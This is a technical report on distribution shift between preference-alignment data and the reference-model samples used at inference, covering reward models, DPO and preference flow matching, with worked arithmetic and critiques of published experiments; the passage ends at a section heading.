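# Distribution shift between preference data and the reference-model samples used at inference

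## Which distributions are involved, and where they come apart

Developers of language models usually finish training with preference alignment. They collect comparisons that record which of two responses to a prompt is better, and use them to train the model towards the kind of response that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. The comparisons cover a fixed set of responses that one or more models wrote earlier, but the resulting method is used on newly generated responses. Distribution shift occurs when the data a method is used on follow a different probability distribution from the data it learned from, and it can arise in preference alignment in several ways.

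Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and it generates a response by sampling from this distribution. Machine-learning researchers call such a model a policy.

### A small model and its larger relatives

OLMo2-1B-SFT is a chat model with about one billion parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but have not yet aligned it with preferences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) aligned it with several datasets in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For one dataset, two larger models from the same family, OLMo2-32B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, each answered every prompt. The larger model's answer always counted as the better one, without anyone judging the answers. This shortcut comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025).

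Each item in such a dataset is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one labeled preferred and the other rejected. Half of the responses came from the 32B model and half from the 7B model, so the data distribution, π_data, is an even mixture of the two. The rejected marginal p0, which is the distribution of the rejected responses alone, is the 7B model's distribution, and the preferred marginal p1 is the 32B model's. The reference policy, π_ref, is the small model that the alignment starts from. None of the data is on-policy, because the model being aligned generated none of it.

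The distribution people most often forget to write down is the inference source, the distribution of responses that reach the learned component in use, including the effect of decoding settings. If somebody trains a scoring network on the pairs above and uses it to choose among the small model's answers, the inference source is the small model, and the network was never trained on corrections of that model's answers.

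### From pairs to an aligned model

Most methods begin with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88% (author's own arithmetic).

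A reward model is a neural network that estimates this score. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The average includes only labelled responses, so the loss barely constrains the network on responses that are rare under π_data, and its scores for them are extrapolations.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N changes no parameters, but it does search for high-scoring responses. With N = 1,000, a kind of response that occurs on average once in a thousand samples will appear in about 63% of batches (author's own arithmetic). If the reward model overrates that kind of response, best-of-N will tend to pick it, even if the reward model is accurate on average.

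Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that π and π_ref give to responses drawn from π, and β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as one reason for the penalty that it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. In other words, the standard recipe already contains a defence against distribution shift. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

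π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, with a one-point difference in reward. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of their joint probability, and at β = 0.5 it gives 88% (author's own arithmetic).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves that formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The β log Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry model. This leaves an implicit reward for the policy being trained, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). DPO puts this reward into the reward-model loss and adjusts the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

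The last family of methods keeps the language model fixed and trains a second network to rewrite its responses. Preference flow matching (*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*, 2024) learns a map from rejected responses to preferred ones.

| Method family | What it learns from | What it receives at inference | What the standard derivation takes as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with best-of-N | Preference pairs | N fresh samples from the reference policy | π_data and π_ref |
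| Reward model with reinforcement learning | Preference pairs | During optimization, samples from a policy that changes with every update | π_data and π_ref at the start; nothing keeps the later policy equal to either |
| DPO | Preference pairs, with π_ref inside the loss | A prompt only; the trained policy generates its own response | π_data and π_ref in the recipe for collecting data; the algebra of the loss does not need it |
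| Learned map | Rejected responses as starting points, preferred ones as targets | Fresh samples from the reference policy | The inference source and p0 |

Papers usually introduce the equality of π_data and π_ref in the set-up rather than among the numbered assumptions, so it is easy to overlook. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) samples both responses from π_ref before an annotator compares them, and the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins the same way. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) handles this better by giving the source of the labelled responses its own symbol and allowing that source to be a reference model or "simply an existing dataset".

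How much it matters whether π_data equals π_ref depends on what one wants from the method. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO-type methods can in principle fit the optimal policy from any data distribution, though their performance varies with the shift between the model and the dataset. Guarantees for finite datasets require stronger assumptions. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) discusses two DPO variants that protect against over-optimization, where the training loss keeps improving but the responses do not. One variant assumes that π_data equals π_ref. The other requires that the base policy is never vastly more likely than π_data to generate a given response. The first assumption is plainly false for the small OLMo model, and nobody has checked the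 second.

### Four causes of a gap

Labelling alone can make the preferred and rejected answers differ in distribution from the samples used at inference, even when one model wrote everything. Suppose the small model answers an arithmetic question correctly half of the time, and an annotator compares two of its answers, picking the correct one where they differ and tossing a coin where they do not. A quarter of the pairs contain two correct answers, a quarter contain two wrong ones, and half contain one of each. The preferred answers are then correct 75% of the time and the rejected ones 25%, against 50% for a fresh sample (author's own arithmetic). This does not harm a reward model, because it trains on both sets of answers, which together are correct 50% of the time. It does affect a map that starts from rejected answers, because the map learned to repair a set that was 75% wrong and at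 inference receives one that is only 50% wrong. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* acknowledges that nobody can sample from the rejected answers at inference, since identifying them would require labels.

A more familiar cause is that other models wrote the responses. The standard example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from 63,967 instructions. Its pool of 17 models ranged from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 and Bard. Four models drawn at random from the pool answered each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Each model therefore wrote about 6% of the responses (author's own arithmetic), and developers aligning a model outside the pool have none from theirs.

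The developer also cannot compute how far apart the two distributions are. That calculation requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, and as Barla and colleagues observe, the owners of proprietary models do not give outsiders the internal scores needed to work it out. In this sense, π_data for UltraFeedback is unknown and will remain so. Cui and colleagues still reported a large improvement when they trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other public data, then used it to apply best-of-N to samples from their own model, UltraLM. UltraLM was among the models that generated UltraFeedback's responses, which may have helped.

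Cui and colleagues mixed the pool so that each style of writing would appear at several levels of quality and style would not reveal the label. With a fixed pair of generators, style can reveal it. Curci and colleagues prove that if the two generators write independently, a classifier that sees only one surface feature, such as the use of bullet points, can recover the label with probability ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|, where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the preferred and rejected generators show the feature. If the 32B model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the 7B model in 30%, bullet points alone would identify the answer labeled better 75% of the time (author's own arithmetic). Collecting more pairs from the same generators does not help, because the rates stay the same. Averaging across tasks can also hide the difference. If the generators differ by 50 points in one direction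 on mathematics and 50 points in the other on chat, the average shows no difference, but a model that can tell mathematics from chat can exploit both.

This matters for the inference source because the small model has its own style. A signal that partly distinguishes the 32B model's habits from the 7B model's is little help in telling which of the small model's answers is good.

The experiments support this. OLMo2-1B-SFT averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before alignment. DPO on the original dataset, for which several models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, raised that average by 4.80 points. DPO on fixed-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average across all the generator pairs tried. Curci and colleagues also trained six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Aya and Mistral families. The original dataset was not designed for these models, but training on it still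 improved all six on average. When they were trained on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, three got worse and the other three either did not change or gained much less. Off-policy data in itself therefore looks tolerable here, though much less so when its source ties style to the label.

Decoding settings can also make the distributions differ. A model generates text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely next token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 90/10 choice becomes roughly 99/1. The effect compounds along the response. Over twenty such choices, the chance of taking the less likely option at least once falls from 88% to 22% (author's arithmetic). Other settings truncate sampling by removing unlikely tokens, so any response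 that contains one has probability zero. If the labelled responses came from truncated sampling and the deployed system samples without truncation, it can generate responses that could never have occurred in the training data.

Replacing the model with a newer version after collecting the labels has a similar effect, as does changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. UltraFeedback, for example, added a randomly chosen principle, such as one on honesty or helpfulness, to the system prompt for each response. So even the 6% of responses that came from a developer's own model were generated under instructions that the model may never receive again.

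The remaining cause is the optimization itself. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the favourable case in which the SFT model wrote all the labelled responses. In that case, the reward model's training distribution matches the policy's, but typically only at the first training step, because each update changes the policy while the reward model stays fixed.

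Ackermann and colleagues argue that this shift matters when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels, training then finds the parameters that fit best on the SFT model's responses, and these generally differ from the parameters that fit best on the current policy's responses. If the network could represent human preferences exactly, and the labelled responses covered enough ground, the two would coincide and the shift would do no lasting harm. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models are misspecified, which seems right, though how badly is an empirical question.

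DPO has the same mismatch, even though it has no separate reward model to become outdated. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes how the policy trains on responses from the reference model but, once deployed, generates from its own distribution, which may be far from the reference model's.

### Shifts in prompts and in judgements

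Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the process that generates preference data as a product of three distributions: one for the prompts, one for the responses given a prompt, and one for the label given a prompt and two responses. Any of them can change between training and use. For example, a chat model trained on homework questions may receive requests for legal advice, or the annotators may have preferred long answers where users want short ones. Collecting fresh responses from the reference policy would not fix either problem if the prompts and annotators stayed the same.

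Kim and colleagues are most concerned about the preference labels. They argue that developers understand and control the process that produces prompts and responses, with the reference policy usually writing the responses, whereas human judgement stays noisy however much data one collects. They are right about human judgement, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists annotator error, and real disagreement about what counts as a good answer, as problems separate from distribution shift. But their argument about responses holds only where the reference policy did write them. The responses in UltraFeedback, the benchmark in their own experiments, came from a pool of 17 models, so the reference policy could not have written them all.

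These shifts are hard to separate in practice because they tend to occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets other than the one they trained on. The datasets differ in prompt length, in who or what wrote the responses, and in what the annotators had to judge. For one safety dataset, annotators chose the safer of two responses, while for another they applied several criteria of responsible AI. The paper therefore does not attribute the drop in accuracy to any one of these factors, and a similar drop elsewhere may also reflect more than a shift in responses.

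The remedy is to vary one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues do this for labels by keeping prompts and responses fixed and flipping the preference probabilities at a chosen rate. Curci and colleagues' main comparison keeps the prompts fixed but changes both the response generators and the labelling rule, since a judge labelled the original dataset and the new ones were labelled according to model size. Their follow-up is more informative on this point because it added generators while keeping the size rule. This recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

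### In what order to ask

Someone with a preference dataset and a model to align should first check whether the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of responses to which it gives positive probability, includes every response that the inference source can generate. This check comes first because reweighting the existing data cannot supply information about responses that could never have been in it. The relevant training distribution is π_data for a reward model and p0 for a map that starts from rejected responses. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models sampled without truncation formally pass this check, since they give every possible response some positive probability. This is weak reassurance, because a response with a probability of one in a trillion is still too rare to appear in the dataset.

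The next step is to measure how much more likely the responses seen at inference are under the reference model than under the training distribution. For UltraFeedback, or any other dataset from models whose probabilities we can't access, we have to estimate this from samples.

A large distributional gap is harmful only if the learned preference signal loses accuracy on the responses it will receive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between the quality of preference prediction under the training distribution and under the optimized policy's distribution. This generalization gap is worth measuring before collecting new data, because closing the distributional gap can make the model worse. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), preference pairs sampled from the small model Phi-2 itself lowered Phi-2's performance.

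It makes sense to choose a repair only after identifying which distributions differ. Some repairs move the model towards the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses when the model that generated the dataset is unavailable, and using the result as π_ref. Other repairs replace the data with fresh responses from the reference policy, or reweight the existing pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* treats the choice as a setting to tune. It tests each algorithm with and without extra fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and combines each option with either the dataset's own responses or one of two selections of the model's responses, for six combinations in all.

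## A case worked through: preference flow matching

The gap between labelled responses and inference samples is easiest to study in preference flow matching, because the method trains on one set of starting points and runs on another, and a short formula gives the difference. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* proposed it as an add-on for models that developers cannot fine-tune, such as commercial models available only through a paid interface.

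### How the method works

The network that rewrites the language model's responses treats each response as a point with a fixed number of coordinates and moves that point through space. Images and robot movements already have this form, but text does not. The paper's text experiment therefore uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks, one that compresses a text into 1,024 numbers and one that turns such numbers back into text.

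Flow matching is the technique for moving the points. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual version, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to realistic data. A velocity field gives every point a direction and a speed at every time t between 0 and 1. To generate an image, one draws Gaussian noise at time 0 and follows the velocities until time 1.

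Preference flow matching changes both ends of the journey. The starting points come from the rejected marginal p0 and the end points from the preferred marginal p1. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt x with its rejected response y⁻ and its preferred response y⁺.
2. Draw a time t between 0 and 1.
3. Find the point y_t = (1 − t)y⁻ + t·y⁺ on the straight line between the two responses, and add a little Gaussian noise.
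4. Adjust the network so that its velocity at that point comes closer to y⁺ − y⁻.

The loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(t, y_t | x) − (y⁺ − y⁻)‖²

Suppose responses are points on a line, and one pair runs from 1 to 3. At t = ½ it passes through 2 with velocity +2. Another pair might run from 2.5 to 1.5 and pass through the same point at the same time with velocity −1. The network can output only one velocity there, and squared error pushes it towards the average, +0.5. A trained flow therefore does not take each rejected response to its own preferred partner. But if the network fits the average velocities exactly and the starting points follow p0, the end points as a whole are guaranteed to follow p1, apart from the slight blur that step 3 adds.

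Sampling from p0 at inference would require labels, so the paper starts from samples of π_ref instead. Standard flow matching doesn't have this problem because it starts from Gaussian noise, which can always be sampled.

### The support condition is printed backwards

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* defends the substitution by assuming "non-deterministic preferences", written as supp(p1) ⊇ supp(p0). This means that every response that can be rejected can also be preferred.

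That formula is reversed. The flow starts from π_ref, so training needs to include starting points like the ones π_ref generates, which means supp(π_ref) ⊆ supp(p0). Every response that π_ref can generate can appear in a pair, where it must be either preferred or rejected, so supp(π_ref) is the union of supp(p0) and supp(p1). This union is contained in supp(p0) exactly when supp(p1) ⊆ supp(p0). The explanation in the paper's appendix has the right direction, since it requires any sample from p1 to have non-zero probability under p0, but the NeurIPS version has the same reversed formula.

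For example, suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C. Annotators always prefer A to the other two but disagree about which of B and C is better, and the developer discards pairs that contain the same answer twice. All three answers then appear among the preferred responses, but only B and C appear among the rejected ones. The printed condition holds, but the reference policy will keep generating A, and the flow was never trained on A as a starting point.

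The slip is harmless under the assumption the paper states in words. If every response has some chance of beating every other response and some chance of losing to it, then p0, p1 and π_ref have the same support, so the inclusion holds in both directions.

The assumption is also stronger than necessary. Suppose both responses in a pair are drawn independently from π_ref, and consider any set of responses that has probability m under π_ref. Both responses fall in that set with probability m², in which case the rejected one is in the set too. So the set has probability at least m² under p0, however strongly the annotators prefer some responses to others. Answer A was an exception only because the developer discarded the duplicates.

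Support inclusion holds automatically when a developer draws the pairs from π_ref and doesn't filter them. It can fail when someone filters the pairs or takes them from another model. Even when it holds, it may help very little, because a response with a probability of one in a million under π_ref may have a probability of only one in a trillion under p0.

### The reference policy is half rejected and half preferred

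The size of the gap follows from a simple observation. Take a pair of independent draws from π_ref and pick one of the two at random, before anyone labels them. It is an ordinary sample from π_ref. Once the label arrives, it turns out to be the rejected response half of the time and the preferred response the other half. Therefore:

π_ref(y) = ½ p0(y) + ½ p1(y)

The arithmetic question in the previous section was a case of this, since 25% and 75% average to 50%.

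The win rate w(y), the probability that y is preferred to a random response from the reference policy, turns this identity into a density ratio. A response that appears in a pair ends up rejected with probability 1 − w(y), and the average win rate over π_ref is ½, so p0(y) = 2(1 − w(y))·π_ref(y) and p1(y) = 2w(y)·π_ref(y). Dividing gives:

π_ref(y) / p0(y) = 1 / (2(1 − w(y)))

A response with a win rate of 0.5 is equally likely at inference and among the training starting points. At a win rate of 0.9 it is 5 times as likely at inference, and at 0.99 it is 50 times as likely (author's own arithmetic). Relative to how often they occur at inference, the best responses are the least common starting points in training, and a bad correction can harm them the most.

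Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove a related identity for image models in *FlowCPO*. They rate each image alone instead of comparing two, so their mixture weights are the shares of good and bad images under the reference model, and these need not be equal.

The identity gives a quick check on any set of preference pairs. The average of any score over fresh reference samples should lie halfway between its averages over the rejected and preferred responses. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* reports these averages for an experiment in which a pretrained generator drew handwritten digits and a classifier's confidence in the intended digit determined the preferences. The rejected images averaged 0.3951 and the preferred images 0.9976. The halfway point is 0.6964 (calculated for this report), but the generator's own images averaged 0.8389.

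The paper does not explain why the difference is so large. Perhaps the researchers kept only some of the pairs, or perhaps each figure is an average over only a few images. In the first case, the identity does not describe this dataset, and the gap between the generator's images and the rejected ones is wider than the formula predicts.

Starting from the generator's images, the flow scored 0.9841 on the digits, higher than reinforcement learning (0.9171) and DPO (0.8936).

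### What the gap does in one dimension

An idealized case shows how starting from the wrong distribution affects the output. All the figures in this subsection are the author's own arithmetic.

Suppose that annotators always choose the better of two responses and that no two responses are equally good. Then w(y) is the share of π_ref's responses that are worse than y, and for a fresh sample from π_ref it is uniform between 0 and 1. If we place each response on a line at its win rate, π_ref has density 1, p0 has density 2(1 − w) and p1 has density 2w.

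| Comparison of π_ref with p0 | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation (the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other) | 0.25 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ p0) | 1 − log 2, about 0.307 nats |
| Largest density ratio π_ref / p0 | Unbounded |
| Share of fresh samples in the top tenth | 10% |
| Share of rejected responses in the top tenth | 1% |

The gap looks modest by the first two measures but has no limit by the third. This is a case of thin overlap, in which every response that can occur at inference could have occurred in training, but the best ones hardly ever did.

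Now suppose that the flow is perfect and carries p0 exactly to p1. Two paths of such a flow can never cross, so on a line the flow keeps responses in order, and each response moves to the place in p1 that has the same rank as its old place in p0. A share 1 − (1 − w)² of p0 lies below w, and a share v² of p1 lies below v. Setting the two equal gives the map:

v = √(2w − w²)

Starting the flow from p0 gives responses with an average win rate of 2/3, the same as p1. Starting it from π_ref gives an average of π/4, or about 0.785 (π alone is the number 3.14…). A π_ref sample with a win rate of 0.5 moves to 0.87. About 44% of the outputs from π_ref samples have win rates above 0.9, compared with only 19% of responses under p1.

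The flow learned how much to improve bad responses, and it makes a similar improvement to responses that were better to begin with. In this case, it therefore overshoots its target in quality.

The same miss occurs in any number of dimensions. The paths of a smooth velocity field never merge, so the flow is reversible, and a reversible map leaves the total variation between two distributions unchanged. If a flow carries p0 exactly to p1, then its outputs from π_ref differ from p1 by exactly as much as π_ref differs from p0, in this case by 0.25. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* says that, given its support assumption, the method is "still theoretically guaranteed" to give samples from p1 when it starts from π_ref. That is false unless π_ref and p0 are the same distribution, which happens only if every response has a win rate of ½ and there is no preference to learn. Support inclusion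 guarantees only that training could have included a starting point like each one that comes up at inference.

The favourable direction, however, depends on the flow keeping good responses ahead of bad ones, which a flow in more than one dimension need not do. Suppose each response is a point in a square, with the win rate on the horizontal axis and an irrelevant, evenly spread feature on the vertical axis. Rotating the square by 180 degrees is a smooth flow that sends a win rate of w to 1 − w, so it carries p0 exactly to p1. But it also carries π_ref to itself, so the average win rate stays at 0.5. Training on straight lines between rejected and preferred responses makes such a rotation unlikely. Still, a flow can match p0 to p1 perfectly without raising the average win rate of fresh samples, so a good fit on the preference pairs does not determine how the flow will behave at inference.

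### The direct test, on a simulated robot

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* compares the two starting distributions directly in one experiment. The experiment uses walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained separate reference policies to imitate recorded behaviour of random, medium and expert quality. They then collected 1,000 pairs of short action sequences from each policy, with both sequences in a pair starting from the same state, and labelled the sequence with the higher true reward as preferred.

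To start from p0 at inference, they drew two sequences from π_ref, used the true reward to pick the worse one, and ran the flow on it. Nobody could do this in deployment. For comparison, they drew two sequences and used the better one without running the flow. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the normalized scores over five random seeds.

| Recorded data | Reference policy alone | Flow from π_ref | Flow from p0 | Better of two, no flow |
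|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.47 ± 0.10 | 1.77 ± 0.13 | 2.03 ± 1.01 | 1.93 ± 0.13 |
| Medium | 60.35 ± 18.16 | 72.59 ± 15.80 | 80.58 ± 1.80 | 76.27 ± 7.97 |
| Expert | 108.62 ± 0.39 | 108.38 ± 0.28 | 109.19 ± 0.37 | 109.08 ± 0.21 |
| Average | 56.81 | 60.91 | 63.93 | 62.43 |

Starting from p0 gave a higher mean than starting from π_ref on all three datasets, though the paper calls the results from π_ref "comparable". The averages across datasets are not very informative, because the medium dataset accounts for almost 90% of the difference between them, and scores from π_ref on that dataset varied enormously from seed to seed. The eight-point difference on medium data is about one standard error, and the difference on random data is about half of one. The difference on expert data is only 0.81 points, but scores there varied so little between seeds that it is about four standard errors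 (this report's calculation, treating the seeds as independent). The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that starting from π_ref slightly lowers the score on expert data, but leaves open whether it lowers the score on medium data by a lot or not at all.

Starting from π_ref beats starting from p0 in the one-dimensional case, but here it did worse every time. One likely reason is that a real flow learns from finite data. If the reward never ties, the best tenth of the action sequences supplies only 1% of the rejected ones, or about ten of the 1,000 pairs, while at inference one sequence in ten comes from that region (author's own arithmetic). A network trained on so few examples from that region may well make good sequences worse. But robot actions also have many dimensions, where even a perfect flow can change how sequences rank, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two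 explanations.

The last column of the table is also useful because the better of two independent draws from π_ref is, by definition, a draw from p1, so a perfect flow started from p0 should tie with it. The flow's mean was higher on all three datasets, and the paper concludes that the flow can align better than an exhaustive search. That conclusion is too strong, because a search over two candidates is not exhaustive and none of the three differences reaches 1.5 standard errors (author's own arithmetic).

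### Why the gains on expert data were small

The full D4RL comparison covered four simulated robots, with three levels of data quality for each. The flow, started from π_ref, scored on average 6.8 points above the reference policy on medium data but only 1.4 points above it on expert data (author's calculation). On two of the four expert datasets, it scored slightly below the reference policy.

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* attributes this to a shifted source distribution. It argues that when the policy is already near-optimal, an arbitrary sample from π_ref is very unlikely to come from p0, so the flow starts from the wrong distribution.

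This explanation does not work because both sequences in each pair came from π_ref, so half of its samples are rejected however good the policy is. The labels depended only on which sequence earned more reward, so a sequence's win rate depends only on its rank among the policy's own sequences. Without ties, the total variation between π_ref and p0 is therefore 0.25 for both an expert policy and a random one, and ties would make it smaller.

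A more ordinary explanation is that little room remained for improvement. When two sequences are both nearly optimal, they differ mostly in ways unrelated to quality, so a network trained to move from the worse to the better one learns mostly noise. Starting from p0 did help on the expert walker2d data, so the source probably matters there too, though the shift is no larger than elsewhere.

Another approach is to avoid the source and train a new policy to imitate the preferred sequences. In the paper's experiments, this policy averaged 35.97 over all twelve datasets, against 63.10 for the flow and 59.97 for the original policy. On expert data, it scored 38.06, down from 109.19. It did better on a few datasets, such as random-quality walker2d data. The preferred halves of 1,000 pairs seem to be too few examples to train a policy from scratch, whereas the flow only has to learn a correction.

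### The text experiment has a second gap

In the only language experiment in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*, the task was to generate positive film reviews. The reference policy was GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels.

The researchers drew the preference pairs at random from the IMDB dataset, so people had written both responses in every pair. They then ran the flow on reviews generated by GPT-2. These reviews differ from samples of p0 because a model wrote them and because no annotator had marked them as the worse response in a pair. The identity π_ref = ½p0 + ½p1 therefore no longer applies, and support inclusion is no longer automatic. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on IMDB reviews should have brought its text closer to the human reviews, though the paper does not measure by how much.

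The researchers also ran the same flow, without retraining it, on a version of GPT-2 that they had already aligned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This third inference source is even further from the rejected reviews. The table shows each method's average classifier score over 100 generated reviews.

| Starting model | No flow | Flow once | Flow five times |
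|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning | −0.36 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
| GPT-2 after PPO | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.79 |

The flow raised the score from both sources. GPT-4 judged the flow's review more positive than plain GPT-2's in all 100 cases. It judged the flow's review more positive than the PPO model's in only 2% of cases after one pass of the flow, but in 85% after five. The flow had 1.5 million trainable parameters, about 1.2% of the number trained with PPO.

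These results show that the method can work despite a double mismatch, at least when the goal is as simple as sounding positive. Whether the mismatch reduced the gains is unknown, because the experiment had no comparison run that started from p0 and no flow trained on pairs written by GPT-2. One pass added 1.00 points to plain GPT-2 and 0.16 to the PPO model. The flow may work less well further from its training data, or the PPO model's reviews may just have been positive already.

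The measurements are narrow too. The classifier that scored the results had also labelled the training pairs, and GPT-4 judged only sentiment. A flow could have scored well on both by moving the 1,024 numbers into a region that the autoencoder decodes into effusive but incoherent text.

Each of the five passes after the first runs on the flow's own output. The paper's theory of repetition instead assumes that each round collects new labels on the improved responses and trains a new flow. If annotators always choose the better response, n rounds amount to keeping the best of 2ⁿ samples. Two such rounds would bring the average win rate in the one-dimensional case to 0.8, while running the original flow twice, with no new labels, brings it to about 0.95 (author's own arithmetic). In the paper's experiments, reusing the flow also worked best on the film reviews. The one-dimensional example predicts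 this result, though the theory does not, because a flow that learned to improve rejected responses keeps improving any response it receives, well past the distribution it was trained to reach.

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 and film reviews is weak evidence of how well the method would work with a current language model. The paper lists long texts as an unsolved problem, since the method must compress every response into a fixed-size embedding.

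### Later methods start from noise

Two flow-based methods from 2026 avoid the problem of sampling from p0. Both align Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that already uses flow matching, and both start from Gaussian noise, as the generator does. Sampling this noise requires no labels, so training and inference share the same source. The gap between the labelled images and the model's own images still appears elsewhere.

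*PC-Flow* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small classifier S(x) to score how much people would like an image. As the generator turns noise into an image, the gradient of log S(x) adjusts the velocity at every step, which steers the process towards images with higher scores. The target distribution is proportional to the generator's distribution multiplied by S(x). This has the same form as p1, which is proportional to π_ref multiplied by the win rate.

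The labels came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images from two other generators, SDXL-beta and Dreamlike. The classifier therefore trained on noisy versions of those generators' images, but at inference it scores half-finished images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This mismatch should matter little early in the process, when all images are mostly noise and look much alike, but the difference between the generators is fully present towards the end. Wang and colleagues report better scores than the unaligned generator on standard measures of image preference, so what the classifier learned evidently transfers to some extent. They did not train a classifier on labelled images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself for comparison, so their results don't show how much the mismatch affects performance.

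FlowCPO changes the generator instead. Han and colleagues train it on a fixed set of pairs with two squared errors, one for preferred images and one for rejected ones. The error for preferred images uses a blend of the current velocity field and a slowly updated copy of it. The error for rejected images uses a mirrored blend, which starts from the copy and moves in the direction opposite to the current field. Training this mirrored blend to reproduce rejected images pushes the current field away from them.

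Their experiments come closer than any others here to varying the source of the pairs. In the in-domain setting, a frozen copy of the generator made 16 images for each prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest automatic scores became the preferred and rejected images. In the out-of-domain setting, the pairs came from a public dataset of about 10,000 human judgements on images from other open models, including FLUX.1-Dev and a larger Stable Diffusion. The table gives scores at one common setting for GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and for how legible the text in images is. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on the preferred images only, and FlowDPO adapts DPO to flow models. For FlowCPO, the out-of-domain column shows the better of two settings.

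| Method | GenEval, in-domain | GenEval, out-of-domain | Text, in-domain | Text, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| RFT | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Han and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the in-domain and out-of-domain results. The drop between them can't be attributed to the use of other models' images alone, because the two settings differ in several ways. The in-domain runs trained a separate model for each task, on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and used the test metric to choose the winners. The out-of-domain runs trained one general model on a smaller dataset unrelated to either task.

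Comparisons within a setting are safer. FlowDPO, which learns from both images in a pair, clearly beat RFT on GenEval when the pairs came from the model itself, but fell behind RFT when they came from other models. FlowCPO kept its lead on GenEval out of domain but lost to RFT on several measures of general image preference. A plausible reason is that a rejected image from another generator shows a mistake the model being aligned would seldom make, so learning to avoid it helps little, while the preferred image is still worth imitating whichever model made it.

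Even the in-domain pairs do not follow the reference distribution. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their data as the product of a fixed best-of-16 procedure rather than exact samples from the distributions in their theory. If quality again has no ties, half of the generator's images fall in the middle half of its quality range, but only about 1% of the best-of-16 and worst-of-16 images do (author's own arithmetic). FlowCPO can tolerate this mismatch because it starts from noise, but a map that starts from rejected responses could not. With ordinary pairs, a response of median quality is equally likely under π_ref and p0. When the rejected response is the worst of 16, a median-quality response is 2,048 times as likely under π_ref as under p0 (author's own arithmetic), even though the same model generated every sample.

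## Checking whether the support condition can hold

Support inclusion can hold even when some density ratios are very large, as they were for the best-of-16 image pairs. The dataset's documentation and the decoding settings are often enough to determine whether inclusion holds without sampling, but they give much less information about the size of the ratios.

### Four grades of overlap

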